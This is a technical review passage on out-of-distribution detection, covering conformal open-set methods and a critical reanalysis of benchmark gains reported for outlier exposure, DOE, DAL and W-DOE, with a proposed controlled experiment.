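Exchangeability also fails when the known data drift after calibration, for instance because the zoo replaces its cameras. One could recalibrate on recent unlabelled inputs, but these may include unknown ones. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) derives a limit on such methods by comparing two cases with identical observations. Suppose the permitted false alarm rate is 5%. In the first case, 5% of recent inputs are unknown, and someone who knew the labels could reject all of these and 5% of the known inputs,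 or 9.75% of the total. In the second, the same low-scoring inputs are all known ones whose appearance has changed, so a method may reject only 5% of the total. A method without labels has to act identically in both cases, so it can be sure of catching only $5/9.75=51\%$ of the unknown inputs that someone with the labels would catch. This is a worst case, and the paper notes that the share can be higher on its benchmarks, where the outliers are far from the known data.

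### When new classes come from the same population

Exchangeability can also yield a guarantee about unseen classes if they come from the same population as the known ones. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider face recognition, where each person is a class and some test images show people absent from the training data. Their method outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

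Standard conformal sets list only classes in the data, so they never contain the right label when the class is new. Xie and colleagues give an example with 100 observations in which the next label has a 50% chance of being new. The standard sets then contain the right label at most 50% of the time, instead of 90%. To fix this, they add a "joker", a symbol that stands for any class not yet seen.

To decide when the joker is necessary, they build on an old method for estimating the probability of discovering a new species. If $M_1$ classes appear exactly once among $n$ observations, their simplest p-value for the hypothesis that the next class is new is

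$$p_{\text{unseen}}=\frac{M_1+1}{n+1}.$$

If the next label is new, it becomes one of $M_1+1$ labels that appear once among $n+1$ observations. Under exchangeability, the last observation is no more likely than any other to have one of these labels. With 199 photographs and nine species that appear once, the p-value is $10/200=0.05$, just low enough to leave out the joker at the 5% level. A refined version also uses the image, counting only the examples whose labels appear once and that are at least as atypical as the new input, according to a score designed for this comparison.

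The complete method divides the permitted error between ordinary classification and tests of whether the class is new. Xie and colleagues chose this division by cross-validation, which their theorem does not cover. On photographs of 2,000 celebrities, the method's prediction sets met the 80% target at every sample size from 2,000 to 6,000, whereas the standard sets fell short at small sizes. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be too cautious, particularly when there are no new classes.

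The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about the population. Suppose all the species in 199 photographs appear at least twice. The p-value is then $1/200=0.005$ for every new input, and the method leaves out the joker at the 5% level even if someone starts uploading X-rays. The guarantee doesn't cover the X-rays, because they are not exchangeable with the photographs. Xie and colleagues distinguish their problem from detecting outliers that come from a different distribution.

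### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

The theorems so far apply to any detector, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object specifically to the common ones in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two. It may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane has some of the features it associates with dogs, because training did not require it to learn features that separate animals from aircraft. The maximum softmax score measures whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

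In one experiment, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. A score based on the distance to the nearest class in feature space had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

The problem persists in larger models. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to features of both known and unknown images, although a real detector would not have the unknown images to learn from. Even this "oracle" had an error of more than 5% on a dataset of similar but unseen classes when it used features from the largest model, which had learned from internet-scale data. A nonlinear detector could separate some images that a linear one cannot, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible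 for feature-based methods. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one unknown dataset made detection of others worse.

Confidence scores also failed often, with an average FPR95 of over 60% across 14 models. The models gave low confidence to known images that fit several ImageNet labels, and the scores separated these from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 60%. In a language test, FPR95 exceeded 90% on two unfamiliar datasets, but one of them has the same three-way task as the training data, so accepting its inputs is arguably correct.

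Li and colleagues do not think outlier exposure solves the problem, because the classifier can still only choose among the known classes, and the features that reveal one kind of outlier may not reveal another. In their CIFAR-10 test, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets with unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on known classes with an altered appearance. Adding an explicit class for outliers had similar limits. A model trained with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as outliers recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

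Their recommendation is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this is

$$P(\text{unknown}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\pi\,p_{\text{new}}(x)},$$

which depends on the density $p_{\text{new}}$ of the unknown inputs. The right question therefore runs into the obstacle that the learnability theorems describe.

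A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows how much $p_{\text{new}}$ matters. The known data are Gaussian with mean 0, the unknown inputs are Gaussian with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the known data gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while ranking inputs as more familiar the lower their value gives 92.1%. If the unknown inputs have mean −2 instead, the AUROC of the second method falls to 7.9%, while that of the density score stays at 85.5%. The density score is therefore the safer choice when we don't know where the unknown inputs are, though it is not the best one in either case.

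Comparing the distribution of scores from many inputs with that of known data does not fully solve this problem. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues that, for almost any single score, a different distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores. If cats and dogs both score 0.9, for example, replacing cats with dogs at that score leaves the histogram unchanged. The alternative distribution may consist entirely of known inputs, as in this example, so the result alone does not imply that a detector will miss unknown ones.

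### How narrow practical domains are

The main reply to the impossibility theorems is that real test domains are much narrower than the spaces in which detection fails. Fang and colleagues argue that some of their impossibility conditions may not hold in practice, and that detection is learnable when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed on benchmarks because the data have convenient properties, such as a gap between known and unknown inputs, and because tests use average cases instead of worst cases.

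The reply is convincing for inputs such as X-rays, which differ from pictures of cats by far more than a single pixel. The domains that defeat every learner in the proofs are artificial, like an interval with one missing point. The reply is weaker for foxes, because the gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and dogs and cats had almost no gap between them in the features that Li and colleagues examined. A sample of known data cannot show whether a gap exists, because the gap's width depends on inputs that are absent from the sample.

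A designer may still have good reasons to make assumptions about the unknown distribution. For a camera above a zoo enclosure, the unfamiliar inputs are mostly keepers, visitors, birds and dirt on the lens, and the designer can photograph examples of each to check how far their features lie from those of the animals. The designer of an app that accepts uploads from anyone has no comparable list to check.

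## Do the experiments show that worst-case training improves detection?

No theorem covers the networks that people train in practice, so the argument for worst-case training depends on benchmarks. Three papers compare it directly with plain outlier exposure: the 2023 papers that introduced DOE and DAL, and the 2025 paper on W-DOE. Qizhou Wang is the first author and Bo Han a co-author of all three, so when one paper retests a method from another, the retest isn't independent.

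The papers share a design. The known data are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) or ImageNet. A network first learns to classify them in the ordinary way, then trains for more epochs (passes through the data) with one collection of surrogate outliers added. Wang and colleagues then average FPR95 over several datasets of unknown inputs. For the CIFAR benchmarks, these are textures, house numbers, and scenes from the Places365, LSUN and iSUN collections. The results vary widely between datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, plain outlier exposure in the DOE paper accepted 12% of the LSUN scenes and 66% of those from Places365.

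### What DOE gained over outlier exposure

The largest reported gain is on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, as the surrogate outliers. Wang and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 45.68% for outlier exposure and 25.38% for DOE, and credit the difference to their robust training scheme. They also tried three established robust methods, and three versions of DOE that change the network's weights without searching for a worst case:

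| Training on CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 45.68% | 87.61% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 46.93% | 89.17% |
| Wasserstein DRO (gradient penalty) | 42.85% | 90.51% |
| Adversarial training | 45.24% | 90.45% |
| Same constant added to every weight | 38.30% | 92.67% |
| Gaussian noise added to the weights | 32.78% | 91.25% |
| Uniform noise added to the weights | 32.50% | 91.55% |
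| DOE | 25.38% | 93.97% |

The established methods barely changed FPR95, and the chi-squared version raised it slightly. Uniform noise lowered it by about 13 points, compared with 20 for DOE. On a first reading, most of DOE's improvement came from disturbing the weights during training, and searching for the worst disturbance added the remaining 7 points.

That reading needs a correction, because the top and bottom rows use different detection scores. For outlier exposure, Wang and colleagues used the maximum softmax score. For DOE they used the largest raw class score, which researchers call MaxLogit. An appendix gives FPR95 for both methods with both scores:

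| Known data | Score | Outlier exposure | DOE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 12.41% | 7.83% | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Raw | 11.07% | 5.15% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 45.68% | 30.50% | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Raw | 35.95% | 25.38% | 10.6 |
| ImageNet | Softmax | 73.80% | 65.20% | 8.6 |
| ImageNet | Raw | 71.25% | 59.83% | 11.4 |

Switching from the softmax score to the raw score, with no change to the training, lowered outlier exposure's result on CIFAR-100 from 45.68% to 35.95%. Wang and colleagues don't state which score they used for the noise and the established robust methods. If it was the softmax score, uniform noise improved on plain outlier exposure by 13.2 points, compared with 15.2 for DOE. If it was the raw score, noise improved on it by only 3.5 points, compared with 10.6 for DOE, and all three established robust methods did at least 6.9 points worse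 than plain outlier exposure.

Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the worst case. DOE searches for weight changes that raise its estimate of regret, but Wang and colleagues also tested a version that searches for the highest loss, as DRO does. With the raw score, the loss version had an FPR95 of 30.33%, and the regret version had 25.74%. Searching for the highest loss was therefore only about 2 points better than uniform noise, even assuming the noise result also used the raw score. The regret version's further 4.6-point improvement came from how DOE estimates regret, since exact regret equals the loss. The two versions had almost the same AUROC, at 94.01% and 94.25%.

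The Gaussian noise is also an imprecise control for DOE's search, because the two changes differ in size. DOE rescales its weight change to a length of at most one before multiplying it by the strength $\alpha$, whereas the Gaussian version draws a value with a standard deviation of one for every weight. For a layer with 10,000 weights, that noise has a length of about 100. Noise of the same length as DOE's change could perform better or worse than the noise in the table.

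Still, DOE's training clearly helped in this setting. Its default configuration had an FPR95 between 25.11% and 25.80% across eight of the paper's CIFAR-100 comparisons. When DOE spent all ten epochs on its warm-up, which is plain outlier exposure, the FPR95 was 35.33%. Training from scratch for 150 epochs gave 46.02% with outlier exposure and 26.47% with DOE, so longer training does not explain the gain.

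Wang and colleagues also repeated the main comparison five times, with averages of 45.0% for outlier exposure and 29.3% for DOE. The DOE average is well above the 25% in the other tables. Both averages are close to the softmax figures, so the repeats may have used that score. Either way, the gap of nearly 16 points between the methods is far larger than the variation between runs.

### The same method with other surrogates

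The DAL paper used the same kind of network and the same five sources of unknown inputs, but drew its surrogates from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection gathered from the web. Its authors also retested DOE. Setting the two papers side by side gives these values of FPR95:

| Method | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, 80 Million | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, 80 Million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
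| No surrogates, softmax score | 53.77% | 50.15% | 76.73% | 78.61% |
| Outlier exposure | 12.41% | 4.67% | 45.68% | 43.14% |
| DOE | 5.15% | 3.97% | 25.38% | 40.95% |
| DAL | not tested | 2.68% | not tested | 29.68% |

DOE's advantage on CIFAR-100 fell from 20.3 points to 2.2. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved by 7.7 points between the papers, slightly more than DOE's advantage over it in the first paper. Plain outlier exposure with the larger collection did better than DOE with the smaller one.

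On CIFAR-100, the larger collection of surrogates improved outlier exposure by only 2.5 points and made DOE 15.6 points worse. These results don't fit the explanation that a good set of surrogates makes worst-case training unnecessary, and nothing in the argument for DOE predicts them either.

Tuning may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues chose DAL's settings using validation data from the new surrogate collection, but ran the competing methods with the settings suggested in their original papers. DOE's settings came from experiments with Tiny ImageNet, and the method can be sensitive to them. In the original DOE experiments, fixing the strength of the weight change at 0.1 gave an FPR95 of 53.20%, worse than plain outlier exposure, while 0.01 gave 27.29%.

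But even methods that use no surrogates had very different results in the two papers. CSI, which learns features by comparing altered copies of known images, had an FPR95 on CIFAR-100 of 83.72% in the first paper and 61.12% in the second. For a detector that measures the distance to the nearest known examples, the figure rose from 50.24% to 59.62%. Differences in code, test images or training are evidently enough to shift a result by ten or twenty points. We therefore can't tell from the two papers how much of DOE's lost advantage was due to the surrogates.

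### Taking DAL's gain apart

The DAL paper reports a 13.5-point advantage over outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, and DAL remained ahead when the experiment was repeated. Over five runs, FPR95 averaged 41.47% for outlier exposure and 30.17% for DAL, with standard deviations of 0.61 and 0.29. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10. The printed average for outlier exposure is 3.40%, but one of the five runs is misprinted as 1.08 when its own results average 4.08. With that corrected, outlier exposure averages 4.00% and DAL 2.61%.

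Some of this gain comes from longer training. Wang and colleagues trained outlier exposure for 10 epochs and DAL for 50, reasoning that DAL needs more time to fit its wider range of outliers. When they also trained outlier exposure for 50 epochs, its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell to 37.35%, reducing DAL's advantage to 7.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the advantage shrank from 2.0 points to 0.4.

The clearest evidence for the worst-case search comes from an experiment that varied only the number of gradient steps DAL takes to find each bad outlier:

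| Search steps | FPR95 on CIFAR-100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.47% | 91.75% |
| 1 | 34.12% | 92.60% |
| 5 | 33.30% | 93.14% |
| 10 | 30.38% | 93.62% |
| 50 | 32.01% | 93.18% |
| 100 | 33.07% | 92.91% |
| 200 | 31.73% | 93.22% |

With no search steps, DAL adds only a tiny random displacement to each surrogate's features and, as expected, performs about as well as outlier exposure trained for 50 epochs. Ten steps lower FPR95 by another 6 points. This improvement comes from the search, since the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

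The lower half of the table is harder to reconcile with the theory. A more thorough search should bring training closer to the worst case that DAL's bound assumes, yet detection was no better after 200 steps than after 10. Perhaps the extra steps overshoot the worst point. Training on moderately hard outliers may also work as well as training on the worst ones, in which case the benefit doesn't depend on finding a true worst case.

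The size of DAL's advantage also depends on the score. With the energy score, which combines all the raw class scores into one number, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 36.98% and DAL had 29.63%. With ASH, which removes the weaker activations inside the network before computing a score, the figures were 33.82% and 29.73%. DAL hardly benefited from these scores, so its advantage shrank to 4.1 points with ASH. The outlier-exposure model in this comparison appears to be the one trained for less time, because its softmax result is the same 43.14% as before. Training it for 50 epochs as well might narrow the gap further.

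Another experiment kept the feature extractor fixed and trained only the last layer. This setting is closer to the theory because the distances between features don't change during training. DAL had an FPR95 of 43.37%, 6.7 points lower than outlier exposure's 50.09%, so the Wasserstein search helps in this setting too. Both methods did better when the whole network was trained, and DAL's advantage doubled, though that larger advantage again includes the effect of the difference in training length.

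### W-DOE and contaminated surrogates

The W-DOE paper returned to Tiny ImageNet and, unlike its predecessors, used the raw score for every method in its repeated runs. These are the averages of five runs, with standard deviations for FPR95:

| Known data | Measure | Outlier exposure | DOE | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 6.02% ± 0.13 | 5.60% ± 0.28 | 4.77% ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 98.49% | 98.68% | 98.82% |
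| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 35.17% ± 0.25 | 26.48% ± 0.98 | 23.55% ± 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 93.14% | 93.74% | 94.37% |

The paper's headline gains over the original form of outlier exposure are 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.3 on CIFAR-100. When both methods use the same detection score, the gains fall to 1.3 and 11.6. The CIFAR-100 gain is still substantial and confirms that DOE beats outlier exposure when the surrogates are Tiny ImageNet. The gain is proportionally smaller by AUROC. W-DOE reduced the share of pairs that the detector ranks wrongly from 6.9% to 5.6%, or by less than a fifth, while it reduced FPR95 by a third. Its benefit is therefore concentrated around the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs.

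The penalty on Wasserstein distance seems to help too, since W-DOE's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 2.9 points lower than DOE's. Wang and colleagues also argue that it makes training more stable, but their standard deviations are little evidence of this. They are 0.94 with the penalty and 0.98 without it, both nearly four times outlier exposure's.

A different experiment mixed known images into the surrogate collection, as might happen when someone gathers surrogates from the web without checking them. Wang and colleagues compared W-DOE with outlier exposure and with WOOD, a method designed for contaminated surrogates. FPR95 on the harder of the two benchmarks was as follows. (The published table labels it CIFAR-10, but the size of the errors suggests that it is CIFAR-100.)

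| Known images among the surrogates | Outlier exposure | WOOD | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.51% | 36.57% | 30.82% |
| 20% | 43.22% | 36.54% | 34.82% |
| 30% | 47.58% | 37.65% | 42.16% |
| 40% | 50.71% | 43.10% | 51.81% |
| 50% | 56.51% | 47.85% | 60.87% |

On the harder benchmark, heavy contamination turned W-DOE's lead of almost 10 points over outlier exposure into a deficit of 4 points. This fits the earlier warning about known images misfiled among the surrogates. On the easier benchmark, W-DOE stayed ahead at every contamination level, but by less than a point at 50%. Modest contamination did not cancel the benefit on either benchmark, so the practical danger is in unfiltered collections.

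Wang and colleagues also tested W-DOE on chest X-rays, which are closer to a real application than house numbers. In one setting, the known classes were enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs, the unknown inputs were fractures, and X-rays with other findings served as surrogates. W-DOE did best, but most methods performed poorly. The known and unknown X-rays look alike in most respects, and a single patient can have both a fracture and an enlarged heart.

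### Larger and harder benchmarks

Outlier exposure is much less effective on ImageNet. In the DOE paper, it lowered the average FPR95 only from 75.32% to 73.80%, while a nearest-neighbour detector that needs no surrogates reached 64.75%. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, also found that outlier exposure performs poorly at large scale despite its success on small benchmarks. Outperforming it on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a method works well.

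Both 2023 papers tested on photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), two collections of scenes and a set of textures. They took their surrogates from the same source, a cleaned version of the full ImageNet collection with over ten thousand classes, of which the DAL paper used a subset:

| Unknown inputs | Outlier exposure, DOE paper | DOE, DOE paper | Outlier exposure, DAL paper | DOE, DAL paper | DAL |
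|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 78.31% | 55.87% | 73.87% | 72.55% | 74.23% |
| SUN (scenes) | 80.10% | 80.94% | 52.60% (unreliable) | 59.06% | 50.76% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 70.41% | 67.84% | 7.92% | 0.72% | 5.83% |
| Textures | 66.38% | 34.67% | 57.34% | 35.11% | 55.49% |

DOE's average gain of 14 points in its own paper came almost entirely from iNaturalist and textures. In the DAL paper, DOE again gained on textures but not on iNaturalist. DAL improved little on either, and its average of 46.57% was worse than DOE's 41.86%. DAL's advantage over outlier exposure is uncertain because of another apparent misprint. The paper lists 52.60% as both outlier exposure's result on SUN and its average over the four datasets. DAL gained 6.0 points if the average is right, but only 1.4 if the SUN figure is right, since the true average would then be 47.9%.

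In the Places365 row, outlier exposure missed 70% of the scenes in one paper and 8% in the other, a difference several times as large as any average gain from worst-case training. The test images seem equally hard in both papers, because a classifier trained without surrogates missed 77% and 74% of them. Perhaps the surrogate subset in the DAL paper contained many scenes that resemble the test images. If so, a lucky choice of surrogates can matter far more than the method that uses them. Wang and colleagues report that W-DOE improves on outlier exposure by 24.6 points on ImageNet, but the repeated runs with equal scores cover only the CIFAR benchmarks.

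Unknown inputs that resemble the known data are another severe test. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, CIFAR-100 as the unknown data and Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary outliers for training, Wang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 53.55% for outlier exposure and 41.55% for DOE. With the larger outlier collection in the DAL paper, FPR95 was 29.40% for outlier exposure, 29.75% for DOE and 25.45% for DAL. The three AUROCs were almost identical, at 94.20%, 94.24% and 94.34%.

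The surrogates in the DAL paper may resemble the unknown inputs from CIFAR-100, because both sets of images came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Wang and colleagues removed surrogates whose labels matched the known classes, but that step does not remove surrogates that look like the test images. The shared source doesn't favour DAL over outlier exposure, since both trained on the same collection, but it does make the test less open than it appears. If the surrogates already resemble the unknown inputs, a Wasserstein ball has little distance left to cover, which would explain why the methods performed so similarly.

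Sun and Liu's Sinkhorn method doesn't solve a worst-case training problem, so its results can't show whether worst-case training improves detection. Good results on images would show only that outliers near the boundary are useful.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The existing comparisons fail to separate up to five possible causes of better detection: a worst-case search, a disturbance of any kind to the outliers or weights, longer training, a better detection score, and surrogates that happen to suit the test. Tuning effort is a sixth. DAL's grid of candidate settings for the CIFAR benchmarks allows 6,000 combinations, while its competitors ran with their published settings.

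A fair test on CIFAR-100 would compare five ways of using the same surrogates. The first is plain outlier exposure. The second and third perturb the surrogates' features, one in a random direction and the other in the direction found by a worst-case search. The fourth and fifth do the same to the network's weights. Within each pair, the two perturbations should have the same length. All five methods would start from the same trained classifier, train for the same number of epochs, try the same number of settings on validation data and use the same scores. The difference within each pair would then be the gain from the search, and the difference between the random version and plain outlier exposure would be the gain from perturbation alone.

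The experiment should also vary the distance between the surrogates and the unknown inputs, since the argument for a Wasserstein ball concerns that distance. One could build four surrogate collections of equal size, starting with one that includes many textures and scenes, then removing in stages the images most similar to the test sets. A separate, fixed network should measure the distances. In DAL's theory, the part of the bound that the ball removes grows with distance until the distance equals the radius, and then stays constant. If the theory holds in practice, the search should add little when surrogates and unknown inputs are close, and more as they move apart, up to about the radius. If the gain is the same at every distance, or if random changes of equal length produce it too, something other than this theory must explain it.

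Five methods, four collections and five repeats make 100 runs, which is feasible for networks of this size. Five repeats would also usually be enough to detect a true gain of one point, because the standard deviations that Wang and colleagues measured for outlier exposure and DAL give a standard error of about 0.3 points for the difference between two averages.

Repeating an experiment can't replace a wide choice of test sets, however. In the main CIFAR-100 comparison, DAL's gain over outlier exposure was 27 points on house numbers, 22 on iSUN, 13 on textures, 5 on Places365 and less than 1 on LSUN. Replacing one of five datasets can change the average by several points, even when the result for each dataset is precise. Experiments should therefore test each distance on many kinds of unknown input and report the results for each kind separately, along with the accuracy on known classes.
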